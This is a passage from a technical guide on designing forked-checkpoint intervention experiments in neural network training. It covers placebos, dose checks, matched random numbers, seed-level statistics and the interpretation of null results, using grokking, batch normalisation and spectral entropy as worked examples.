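The factor 2(w₁² + w₂²) is the trace of the Hessian from that example, which was about fifty times as large in the rescaled network. The same step therefore moves that network's output about fifty times as far, so rescaling also effectively raises the learning rate. The change in the metric also doesn't last. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness soon returned to a more typical value with further training. Rescaling also can't change a metric designed to be insensitive to it, such as the Rényi sharpness of Zhang and colleagues.

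### What the experiment needs

In a later paper, Truong cites a standard from language model research, under which a good intervention changes one intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and comes with a prediction of which way behaviour should change. Meeting this standard takes several checks, and the early ones are needed to interpret the later ones.

The first step is to check that the intervention moved the metric, and the result can depend on when this is checked. Fifty steps after the insertion, Speck and Shepard's models predicted the passage they had seen better than models that hadn't seen it, by 0.039 nats (a unit of loss) for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and this held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. They also found no effect on the final test loss, but they warn that this doesn't show that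 one example does nothing, because they measured the loss after the passage's effect had decayed.

A check can also pass for a trivial reason. At the step of the insertion, the training loss differed between the two passages (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁶). But the networks were still identical then, so this result shows only that the texts differed, as two texts with different punctuation also would.

Next, the researcher should move the metric both up and down. Truong trained networks until they had memorised their training examples, then forked each one into four branches at step 800. One branch trained freely, and the other three held the weight norm at its value at the fork, 15% above it, or about 13% below it. The table gives the median number of steps from the fork to grokking, over 12 seeds, for two versions of the task.

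| Branch | Remainder after division by 59 | Remainder after division by 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm held lower | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its value at the fork | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held higher | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The delay rose with the held norm in every seed. If the repeated rescaling itself had caused the delay, the branches with a higher and a lower norm should both have been slow. The branch held at its original norm serves as a placebo, because it is rescaled in the same way but its starting norm is unchanged. It is slower than the free branch because the free branch's norm goes on to fall, so comparing the raised branch with the free one would have exaggerated the effect of raising the norm.

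Reversing an intervention may not reverse its effect. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied rules that language models learn during pretraining. Removing the training examples that supported a rule destroyed it. Putting back a matched amount didn't restore it, whether the examples were spread evenly or concentrated early or late, though in one run the rule returned completely while the extra examples lasted, then collapsed again. A researcher who had tested only removal might have wrongly recommended adding examples to restore the rule.

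Testing an intervention at several doses helps to distinguish a metric that has no effect from an intervention that is too weak. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that its edits to the activations of language models had no more effect at high doses than at low ones. It argues that its null results therefore did not come from too small a dose, but the strength of this argument depends on the range of doses tested.

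Very large doses can disrupt more than the metric. In Truong's experiments, the time to grok rose roughly exponentially with the norm for norms up to 15% above the reference value. At 25% above it, networks grokked after about 25,400 steps in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but had not grokked by 60,000 steps in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors had apparently triggered the transition in the 32-bit runs, and Truong left that dose out of the fit.

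A placebo should be as strong as the real intervention but leave the metric unchanged. For his placebo, Howe used the same extra loss term at the same strengths but assigned the number pairs to groups at random. With the true groups, 22 of 30 runs generalised within the limit of 50,000 epochs, compared with none of 20 with random groups and all ten with no intervention. The placebo was harmful because a network can satisfy random groups only by memorising them, so part of the difference between true and random groups comes from that harm.

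Howe therefore tried grouping pairs by their difference, which is the wrong structure for addition but uses the same kind of features. Fourteen of these 15 runs generalised, though typically later than untouched runs with the same seed. Only the true groups gave large speed-ups, up to 2.75 times in the best run, and at the two lower strengths even the true groups slowed the typical run. The experiment supports a more modest claim than the raw comparison of 22 in 30 with 0 in 20 suggests.

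Running more seeds can't make up for a missing control. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) describes an effect that appeared with 5 seeds and again with 20, where it reached p < 10⁻⁵ across 12 configurations. The effect came from comparing datasets of different sizes, which only a size-matched control could reveal.

Finally, the researcher should measure the other metrics that might explain the outcome and, if one changed, hold it fixed or restore its original value. Howe took the inflated weight norm from each run with true groups and imposed it, epoch by epoch, on a run without the extra term. None of these 15 runs generalised, so the higher norm can't have produced the benefit.

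Truong did the reverse, leaving the weight norm raised and dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. When the task was to find the remainder after division by 59, raising the norm by 15% had increased the median time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Returning the logits to their original size removed 83% of that increase, and 89% of the corresponding increase when the divisor was 97. The time to memorise the training examples barely changed, so rescaling the logits had not simply sped up learning in general.

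Whether the change in the logits is an off-target effect depends on the claim being tested. In these networks, scaling up the weights necessarily scales up the logits, so the norm can be described as delaying grokking through the logits. But if the claim is that the norm itself matters, as a measure of how simple the solution is, then the logits count as a separate way of causing the delay. The logits are the better target in practice, since Truong could shorten the delay without lowering the norm.

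### The effect per unit of the metric

Interventions of different strengths are easier to compare after dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the metric:

effect per unit = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (M₁ − M₀).

Y₁ and M₁ are the average outcome and metric with the intervention, and Y₀ and M₀ are the averages without it. If a penalty raises M by 0.4 and accuracy by 0.02, the effect is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 of accuracy per unit of M.

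This number describes the metric only if the penalty reaches accuracy *solely through M*. Economists use the same ratio and call such an intervention an instrument. If the penalty also has an off-target effect d, and b is the true effect of one unit of M, then

Y₁ − Y₀ = b(M₁ − M₀) + d,

and the ratio comes out as b + d/(M₁ − M₀). A placebo penalty gives an estimate of d. If it also raises accuracy by 0.02 while leaving M alone, then d accounts for the whole gain and nothing is left for M to explain. If it raises accuracy by 0.015, the remaining 0.005 gives an effect of 0.0125 per unit, a quarter of the original estimate. The subtraction works only if the placebo has the same off-target effect as the real penalty. A harmful placebo like the random groups would make the metric look better than it is.

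An intervention that barely moves M is also risky, because the formula divides any off-target effect by the change in M. An off-target effect of 0.01 adds 0.025 to the ratio when M moves by 0.4, but 0.2 when M moves by only 0.05.

Testing the penalty at several doses can help, but only against some side effects. If switching on the penalty has the same side effect at every dose, a plot of the change in Y against the change in M is a straight line with slope b and intercept d. If the side effect grows with the dose, the line can pass through the origin and have the wrong slope, even when M has no effect on Y.

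Truong's figures show how much the answer can depend on the route considered. In the version with 59, raising the norm by 15%, or about 8.2 units, added 8,925 steps, which is about 1,090 steps per unit. Returning the logits to their original size removes 83% of that increase, leaving about 190 steps per unit for any other route.

### Noise after batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a layer that adjusts each neuron's activity to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Networks with it generally train faster. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy designed it to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, in which a change to one layer's weights changes the distribution of inputs to later layers, which then have to adapt. Reducing this shift became the accepted explanation for the faster training, although *Exponential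 convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that nobody had rigorously shown it was the cause.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, kept the batch normalisation layer but put the distribution shift back. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance different from 1, both redrawn at every step, so the distribution of inputs to the next layer kept changing. As a manipulation check, they plotted the activations during training and found that the distributions were less stable in the noisy network than in the one without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one with no batch normalisation.

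If stable inputs caused the fast training, the noise should have removed most of the speedup. Off-target effects are unlikely to explain this null result, because the noise would need to have some hidden benefit that happened to cancel the harm from the shift.

Santurkar and colleagues also added the same amount of noise to the plain network, which then failed to train at all. This confirms that the noise was large, but it also suggests another explanation. Unstable inputs may hurt an ordinary network, and batch normalisation may make the network tolerate them, since each later normalisation layer can partly correct the disturbance from the layer before. The experiment is evidence against the idea that batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs stable, but it doesn't show that unstable inputs are harmless in general.

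Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift in a way closer to what the optimiser uses, in case the mean and variance of the inputs were the wrong measure. For each layer, they computed the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers, and took the difference as the shift. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as plain ones, and often more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network without non-linearities. The plain version had almost no shift throughout training, while the two gradients were almost uncorrelated in the version with batch normalisation. The normalised version still trained far better.

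They argue that batch normalisation smooths the loss surface, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. When they measured how much the gradient changed along its own direction, networks with and without the layer differed by nearly two orders of magnitude. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding the layer makes the loss smoother. Other kinds of normalisation also smoothed the surface and sped up training, even though they made the inputs less stable than in a plain network.

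This evidence for smoothness is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift, because Santurkar and colleagues had no intervention that changed smoothness alone. Each kind of normalisation also changes many other things. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* suggests that batch normalisation may also help by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently.

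### Spectral entropy and grokking

The noise experiment found no effect where the accepted explanation predicted one. A positive result needs more controls, because a side effect can produce it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, proposed that networks grok when their internal activity becomes concentrated in a few directions. They recorded the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and computed how the variance is distributed over the d possible directions. If p_k is the share of the variance along direction k, the normalised spectral entropy is

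H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d.

H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly across directions and 0 if it all lies along one. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. In every run, H dropped markedly before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

To test whether the drop matters, Truong and colleagues interfered with the activations at every training step. Before computing the loss, they replaced each example's activations z with a blend of 90% of its own and 10% of another example's from the same batch:

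z_new = 0.9 z_own + 0.1 z_other.

All ten networks still grokked, but on average at step 19,420 instead of 14,360, a delay of about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). Mixing might have caused this delay by changing the weight norm, so they ran 30 more networks with mixing and rescaled the weights throughout training to match the norm in the ordinary runs. Of these, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, on average at step 22,664, a delay of about 8,300 steps (p = 0.00005). This average leaves out the two that did not, so it probably understates the delay.

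The matched norm makes it unlikely that mixing delayed grokking by changing the norm. The experiments that held the norm at different values suggest that it still has a large effect on grokking. The rescaling may also have added to the delay, which was about 3,300 steps longer with rescaling than without. Runs with rescaling but no mixing would have tested this.

The experiment used only one strength of mixing, moved entropy in only one direction and had no placebo. A placebo would have been especially useful because mixing doesn't directly raise entropy. When examples are paired at random, blending multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k and the entropy H stay the same. Mixing immediately contaminates each example with activity from another, which makes the right answer harder to read off. Any effect on entropy has to come later, through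 how the network learns. The contamination might slow learning and so delay both the fall in entropy and grokking, without either causing the other.

Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold of 0.609. If it did so throughout, crossing the threshold isn't necessary for grokking, since all ten networks grokked anyway. Low entropy doesn't seem to be sufficient either. In a simpler network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

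That network lacked Fourier alignment, a measure of how closely the main directions of activity match the sine and cosine waves that transformers use to solve this task. In the transformers, alignment rose as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. Alignment is therefore an obvious alternative explanation to entropy, and Truong and colleagues say they could not design a clean experiment to separate the two.

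They call their evidence "interventional" rather than "causal", the word used in earlier versions of the paper, because mixing may have side effects they didn't measure. It could alter the gradients that flow back through the blended activations, the optimiser's running estimates of the size of those gradients, or the behaviour of the attention layer. They write that a fully causal claim would require changing entropy at random across runs while controlling everything else about the training dynamics, which to their knowledge nobody has done for any proposed explanation of grokking. The distinction is sensible, but elsewhere in the paper they still call entropy collapse "the primary causal driver of generalisation".

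## Running a forked comparison

After choosing an intervention and its controls, a researcher has to fork the run so that the branches differ in nothing else, and repeat the fork often enough to tell an effect from noise. Truong's experiment with the pulse of weight decay, in networks learning modular addition, illustrates both steps.

### Choosing the checkpoints

The researcher should fix a rule for choosing which checkpoints to fork before seeing how any of them respond. Anyone who forks many checkpoints and reports only those with the largest effects will overstate the effect, because those effects are large partly by chance.

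Truong developed the procedure on five pilot seeds, then trained two runs from each of ten new seeds, one with a weight decay of 0.5 and one with 1.0. Truong scanned every run every 100 steps and sorted the scanned points into a 3 × 3 grid by weight norm and training loss. Each run contributed one point per cell, the one nearest the cell's centre. Truong excluded points whose weight norm was still within 5% of its starting value, and all points after the test accuracy first reached 95%. Accuracy in these runs can dip below 95% again long after grokking, so a rule based only on current accuracy would have readmitted those late checkpoints. Six of the nine cells had enough seeds at both weight-decay settings, and together they held 114 checkpoints.

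The result can depend heavily on the fork point. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model by about one part in 100,000 and continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same text. When they forked at step 2,000, the two copies' updates differed after 200 steps by 96% of the size of an update, compared with 4% when they forked at step 4,000. An effect measured at one fork point may therefore be much harder to detect at another, or may not exist there.

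### Restoring the training state

The optimiser's state matters as much as the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to set the direction and size of the next step. Liu and colleagues disturbed the weights or one of these averages, again by about one part in 100,000. As a fraction of the update's size, the distance between the branches' updates after 200 steps, averaged across ten checkpoints, was 0.505 for the weights, 0.507 for the gradient average and 0.529 for the squared-gradient average. Starting one branch with an empty optimiser is a far larger disturbance than any of these.

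The learning-rate schedule and the position in the data must also resume where they stopped. Truong's 20 runs used two weight-decay settings, so the program read the setting from the restored optimiser rather than from a shared configuration file. A restored copy can also share memory with the checkpoint, in which case training one branch may overwrite the state from which the other is about to start. Truong's program checked every branch for this.

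The state of the random-number generator is easy to forget when restoring a snapshot. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows the consequences, using saved states of AI agents rather than training runs. Exact snapshots restored into a newly started program continued differently from the original in 9 to 24 of 24 cases, depending on the set-up. Once the random-number state was restored too, all 24 matched. Before that fix, five restarted copies of the same snapshot had matched one another exactly but differed from the original, so a match between restarted copies doesn't prove that the restoration is complete. The control should therefore be a new branch, restarted in the same way as the intervention branch, not the rest of the original run.

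### Sharing the random numbers

Sharing batches and random numbers between the branches removes a lot of noise. In Liu and colleagues' small-model experiments, branches that differed only by a tiny disturbance at the fork stayed within 0.06 nats of each other in held-out loss, while branches that saw the text in different orders differed by about 0.5 nats.

Two branches given the same seed can still see different data. If the intervention adds random noise to a layer, it uses random numbers that the control branch uses to choose its next batch, and the branches see different data from that step on. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the same problem in simulations of a programme to prevent deaths in childbirth. Pairs of simulations that shared only a seed were less alike than pairs that matched the individual random numbers.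 Truong avoided the problem by computing the sequence of batches in advance. Giving the intervention its own random-number generator also works.

The hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, reports that the training losses of two runs with the same seed already differed by about 0.00001 nats at the second step. Most software libraries can switch this behaviour off, but they then run more slowly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a slowdown of around 15% for the library it tested.

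Truong switched off nondeterminism and then checked that the setting worked. The program ran the control branch twice from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and each time the weights, optimiser state and logits of the two runs had to match bit for bit. Comparing accuracies would be too lenient, since two quite different networks can have the same accuracy.

### Changing one thing and measuring the difference

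The researcher now changes one setting on one branch. In Truong's experiment, this is the pulse that triples the weight decay for 200 steps. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* tests whether the learning rate affects how far back an optimiser should average past gradients, using a language model of 124 million parameters. In particular, it tests whether the best averaging length for weaker directions of change shifts relative to the best length for the strongest. Eight pairs of branches started from checkpoints at step 300 and trained on identical batches, with one branch in each pair at a high learning rate and the other at a low one. The researchers fixed the statistic, the number of pairs and the rule for interpreting the result before submitting the jobs.

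The difference was +0.073 on their scale (p = 0.046). Runs that used the two learning rates from the start had differed by +0.169. The two results are compatible because a fork measures only the effect of changing the setting from the fork point on.

The researcher should choose the outcome and the horizon in advance too. Truong used the test loss because accuracy would have hidden most of the response. At 500 steps, accuracy was still below 1% for 61% of the checkpoints and above 99% for another 14%, so the difference in accuracy between branches would have been close to zero there whatever the pulse did. Truong fixed 500 steps as the main horizon and also recorded results at 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A short horizon can mislead about the final outcome, but results at a longer one are noisier.

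One pair of branches can't show how large that noise is, so Truong ran each fork three times with fresh random numbers. Across 114 checkpoints, that made 342 pairs, or 684 branches. The scatter among the three differences from one checkpoint is the continuation noise that remains after pairing. Truong also used different random numbers at different checkpoints. Otherwise, an unusual sequence of batches would have shifted the results at all the checkpoints, and the calculation would have treated this shared shift as independent evidence.

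### Counting seeds instead of branches

The 342 pairs come from only ten seeds. Checkpoints from one run share a history, and the two runs with the same seed share their starting weights and batches. Truong therefore treated everything from one seed as a single unit, a seed block, when computing uncertainty. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) applies the same rule to a fine-tuning experiment with 40 training states and four branches from each, noting that they "are not additional independent training seeds".

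A formula makes the reason clear. With S seeds, C checkpoints per seed and R repeats per checkpoint, the average effect has variance

V_seed/S + V_checkpoint/(S × C) + V_continuation/(S × C × R).

V_seed is the variation of the effect between seeds, V_checkpoint is the variation between checkpoints from the same seed, and V_continuation is the continuation noise. More repeats reduce only the last term, and more checkpoints reduce the last two. A thousand repeats from a single checkpoint would measure the effect at that checkpoint very precisely but provide almost no information about the effect with another seed.

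The simplest analysis that accounts for this is to average the differences within each seed and run the significance test on those averages. Truong computed confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole seed blocks at random and measuring how much the result changed.

### How reproducible the response was

Truong wanted to know whether a checkpoint responds to the pulse in a characteristic way, or whether fresh random numbers change the response as much as a different checkpoint would. The model for the response D, the difference in the logarithm of the test loss, is

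D = average + grid cell + weight-decay setting + run + checkpoint + continuation noise.

The last two terms supply the two variances that matter. The continuation variance comes directly from the scatter between the repeats at each checkpoint. The checkpoint variance takes one more step. An average of three repeats still contains a third of the continuation variance, so, after removing the effects of the cell and the run, Truong subtracted that third from the variance of the checkpoint averages. At 500 steps the results were 0.1334 for checkpoints and 0.00945 for continuation noise. The reproducibility score is the checkpoints' share of the total:

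0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.00945) = 0.934.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.894 to 0.967. Taking square roots of the variances gives standard deviations on the logarithmic scale of 0.365 for differences between checkpoints and 0.097 for fresh random numbers. A typical difference between checkpoints therefore multiplies or divides the pulse's effect on the test loss by about 2.3, while fresh random numbers typically multiply or divide it by about 1.25.

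The score falls to 0.594 at 1,000 steps and 0.531 at 2,000. Truong reports that the checkpoint variance grew over this period, but the continuation variance grew much faster. The scores imply that the continuation variance was 7% of the checkpoint variance at 500 steps, 68% at 1,000 and 88% at 2,000. The checkpoints still responded differently from one another, but a single pair of branches no longer measured the difference well.

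We can also use these variances to decide how to divide compute between repeats and seeds. Running three repeats per checkpoint instead of one reduces the variance of a checkpoint's result by only 4% at 500 steps, because continuation noise was small, but by 31% at 2,000 steps. Repeats are necessary for measuring the noise, but at 500 steps a study of the average effect would gain more from extra seeds.

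The score measures how much the pulse's effect depends on the checkpoint, so a high score doesn't mean a large effect. If the pulse had halved the test loss at every checkpoint, the score would have been zero because the effect would have been the same each time. Testing whether a metric drives an outcome requires the average difference and its uncertainty.

### Predicting the response without a fork

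Forking takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict a checkpoint's response from measurements of the checkpoint alone. Truong's fifteen descriptors did this within a run but not reliably across runs. They include how evenly each weight matrix stretches different directions, how many directions the activations fill, and the angle between the gradient and the weights. The within-run correlation was between 0.33 and 0.46 on held-out seeds, even after Truong removed the part of each descriptor that could be predicted from the weight norm and the two losses.

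Across runs, the real descriptors improved the matches by 16.1%, but the typical shuffled placebo improved them by 12.9%, so most of the apparent gain did not come from information about the individual checkpoint.

Truong then added an artificial signal to the descriptors to see whether the test could have detected a real one. The test detected the artificial signal only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real descriptors, so the test may have missed a weak link between runs. The study also covers only one small network on one task. Still, the result is a reason not to use a similar-looking checkpoint from another run as a control, and to compare two branches from the same checkpoint instead, which avoids having to decide which similarities matter.

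### What pairing saves

Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs and the intervention raises it by 0.01. The difference between two separate runs has variance 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. The outcomes of two branches from one checkpoint are correlated, and if the correlation is r, the variance of their difference is

2 × 0.02² × (1 − r).

At r = 0.9 this is 0.00008, a tenth as much. The number of differences needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

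n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect².

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. For separate runs, n = 7.85 × 0.0008/0.0001 = 62.8, so the experiment needs 63 runs with the intervention and 63 without. For branches, n is 6.28, so 7 pairs are enough. The forked comparison therefore needs 14 branches and seven parent runs trained up to the fork, instead of 126 separate runs.

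| Correlation between branches | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0 | 63 |

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but with seven pairs the researcher has to estimate it from seven differences. Using the t distribution to allow for this lowers the chance of detection to closer to 70%. With nine pairs, it is above 80% again. The correction is much larger for very small experiments. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), which compares training methods on three shared seeds, notes that the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.303 with that few. A sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive, can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, even if all three differences have the same sign.

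The seven pairs also have to come from seven seeds, because seven pairs from one checkpoint would be enough to detect an effect only at that checkpoint.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy. Sharma trained the government with and without a basic income for citizens, using the same 22 seeds each time. The correlations between matching runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and on the government's goal. In one case, the paired analysis gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change in a standard index of wealth inequality. Ignoring the pairing in the same runs gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves open whether inequality fell. Sharma points out that pairing doesn't reduce variance when the correlation is zero and increases it when the correlation is negative.

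These were whole runs with a shared seed, not forks. The same approach can fail with neural networks that classify images, because they are much more sensitive to small changes.

### Why branches drift apart

At the fork, the two branches are identical. The intervention then changes the weights slightly, so the next batch produces a slightly different gradient on each branch, and the following update makes the weights differ more. The correlation between the outcomes is

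r = V_shared / (V_shared + V_private),

where V_shared is the variance due to everything the branches have in common and V_private is the variance that each has for itself. The private part starts at zero and grows as the branches separate. The batches are still the same, but the two networks no longer react to them in the same way.

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice with identical randomness, except that in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were close to 90%. A researcher who forked a run at the start and compared accuracies after three epochs could have attributed a ten-point difference to their intervention, when a change as small as a rounding error was enough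 to produce it.

They then repeated this with 100 runs, changing a different weight each time. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when all sources of randomness varied. A rough calculation, 1 − 0.21²/0.26², gives a correlation of only 0.35 between runs that share all their random numbers from the start. For the test loss, it is about 0.1. Pairing whole runs by seed would therefore do little to reduce the noise here.

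Holding just one source of randomness fixed is no better, because varying either the starting weights or the data order is enough to make the runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both sources varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five models in each group, these numbers are practically the same.

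This sensitivity changes during training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained image classifiers to a chosen step, copied each network, added a small disturbance to one copy and finished training both with identical batches and random numbers. They then measured how far the training loss rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. This rise is called a barrier, and if there is none, the two networks have ended up in the same valley of the loss surface.

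Disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through. Past the halfway point, a barrier appeared only after a disturbance a tenth as large as the network's starting weights. A longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, but no combination removed the sensitivity at the start.

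These results suggest forking after the first phase of training if the research question allows it. But when Summers and Dinneen held all the randomness fixed for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let it vary, the final accuracies differed almost as much as when it varied from the start. Two things probably explain the difference from the earlier results. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let new randomness in at every later step, as happens when a researcher repeats a fork with fresh random numbers. Also, two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers to individual questions, so their accuracies may not match.

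Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is generally far more stable than training from scratch, but that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable for the language model BERT.

How quickly the correlation decays also depends on which outcome is measured. In Liu and colleagues' language model, the tiny disturbance at step 2,000 changed the most likely next token in 35.7% of positions within 200 steps, while the average loss stayed nearly the same. On a set of 200 common-sense questions, 28 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0% because as many answers became correct as became incorrect. A fork that works well for average loss may therefore need many more pairs when the outcome is the model's answer to a single question.

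The learning rate helps predict where branches will separate fastest. Across ten checkpoints from one of their runs, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the learning rate at the checkpoint and the separation 200 steps later. But the learning rate also fell as training went on, so these data can't show whether it caused the separation. A large intervention can also separate the branches. In the childbirth simulations, matching runs were less alike when the programme reached 90% of women than when it reached 10%.

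For these reasons, a correlation of 0.9 is not a safe assumption when planning an experiment. A few pilot forks with the intended dose, outcome and horizon give a rough estimate of the correlation, which the experimenter can then use to calculate how many pairs to run.

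## Reading the result of a fork

When the branches have finished, the researcher has two differences to interpret: how far the metric moved and how far the outcome moved.

| Metric | Outcome | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Moved as intended | Moved as predicted | The metric may drive the outcome, but so may an off-target effect until a placebo makes that unlikely |
| Moved as intended | Moved the other way | Evidence against the claimed direction, unless the intervention did some separate harm |
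| Moved as intended | No detectable change | Evidence against an effect, but only if the confidence interval is narrow |
| Did not move | Moved | The intervention works by another route, or the change is noise |
| Did not move | No detectable change | Nothing, because the experiment didn't test the metric |
| Moved the wrong way | Any | At best an unplanned test in the opposite direction, which needs repeating on purpose |

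If the metric never moved, an improved outcome shouldn't be credited to it. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that propose and test changes to a recommender system, gives an example from ordinary training. One change added a gate, a component meant to strengthen or weaken each input. The AUC, a measure of how well the system ranks items, rose by 0.0003. But the training log showed that the gate's activation had stayed near zero throughout because of how its weights were initialised. So the gating didn't produce the gain, and the system didn't record the change as a success.

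### Null results

A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the experiment was too small. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test for claims that an intervention made no material difference. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin ε, below which an effect would be too small to matter. Afterwards, the researcher computes a 90% confidence interval for the mean of the seed averages. The claim holds at the 5% level if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

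Suppose a researcher forks runs from nine seeds, sets the margin at 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and finds an average difference of 0.1 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, the 90% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so any effect is too small to matter. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.84. Neither result is significant, but only the first supports a claim of no material effect. An effect can also be both significant and negligible. With an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval excludes zero, but the 90% interval, from 0.11 to 0.49, still lies within the margin.

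The original correlation suggests another threshold, which is the effect the intervention would have if the correlation were entirely causal. Suppose that across runs, one extra unit of the metric goes with two extra points of accuracy, and that the intervention raised the metric by 0.5 units. Accuracy should then have risen by one point, and the interval from −0.09 to 0.29 rules that out. But if the intervention had raised the metric by only 0.05 units, the predicted rise would be 0.1 points, which is what the researcher observed. The same null result would then be no evidence against the metric. The manipulation check therefore has to establish how far the metric moved.

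The outcome measure must also be sensitive enough to show a change, and accuracy mostly wasn't in Truong's networks at 500 steps. A harmful side effect can cancel a real benefit of the metric, so a placebo helps in interpreting null results as well as positive ones.

### What a short fork can miss

Even a precise result holds only for the length of training over which the researcher measured it. Some changes make training worse at first and better later. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found this with warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak. They trained language models from scratch with many combinations of warm-up length and peak rate. In one comparison at a high peak rate, the run with the longer warm-up was behind at first and overtook the other only after both warm-ups had ended. The best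 of their 128,000-step runs spent between 23% and 39% of training on warm-up, depending on the model's size. Someone comparing losses early in training would have chosen a much shorter warm-up.

They explain the reversal with a bowl-shaped loss that curves more steeply in some directions than in others. One step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining loss in a direction of curvature h by

(1 − ηh)².

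Suppose that at the peak learning rate, ηh is 0.02 in a gentle direction and 1.995 in a steep one, where each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. Each step multiplies the loss by about 0.96 in the gentle direction and 0.99 in the steep one, so after 100 steps about 2% of the gentle direction's loss remains, but 37% of the steep direction's. During warm-up, the learning rate passes through values that put ηh close to 1 in the steep direction, and a single step at such a value removes nearly all of the loss in that direction. A longer warm-up therefore slows progress in the gentle direction, which matters early, but also removes error in the steep direction that would otherwise shrink slowly.

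*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) describes the same kind of trade-off when people tune learning rates on short-term loss. The learning rates that give the lowest loss after a few steps do worse in the long run because the optimiser makes too little progress in low-curvature directions.

Measuring the outcome at several horizons lets the researcher see whether the difference is growing, shrinking or about to change sign. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to losses from the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warm-ups for horizons of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warm-ups gave losses 0.0016 above the best they had tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warm-up of 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for one lasting 10% of training. But they had a theory of warm-up that suggested the form of the formula. Most metrics have no such theory,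 so the researcher would have to extend the curve by eye, which is risky.

A long horizon can also hide the effect of a brief intervention. For example, an experiment might reset the optimiser's running average of past gradients. If the average keeps a fraction β of its value at each step, half of the old contents are gone after log 0.5 / log β steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 69 for β = 0.99. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest maintaining such an intervention for one or two of these half-lives and reporting both an early effect and a final one. An early effect without a final one means that the intervention changed training but training later recovered.

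### Why the fork point matters

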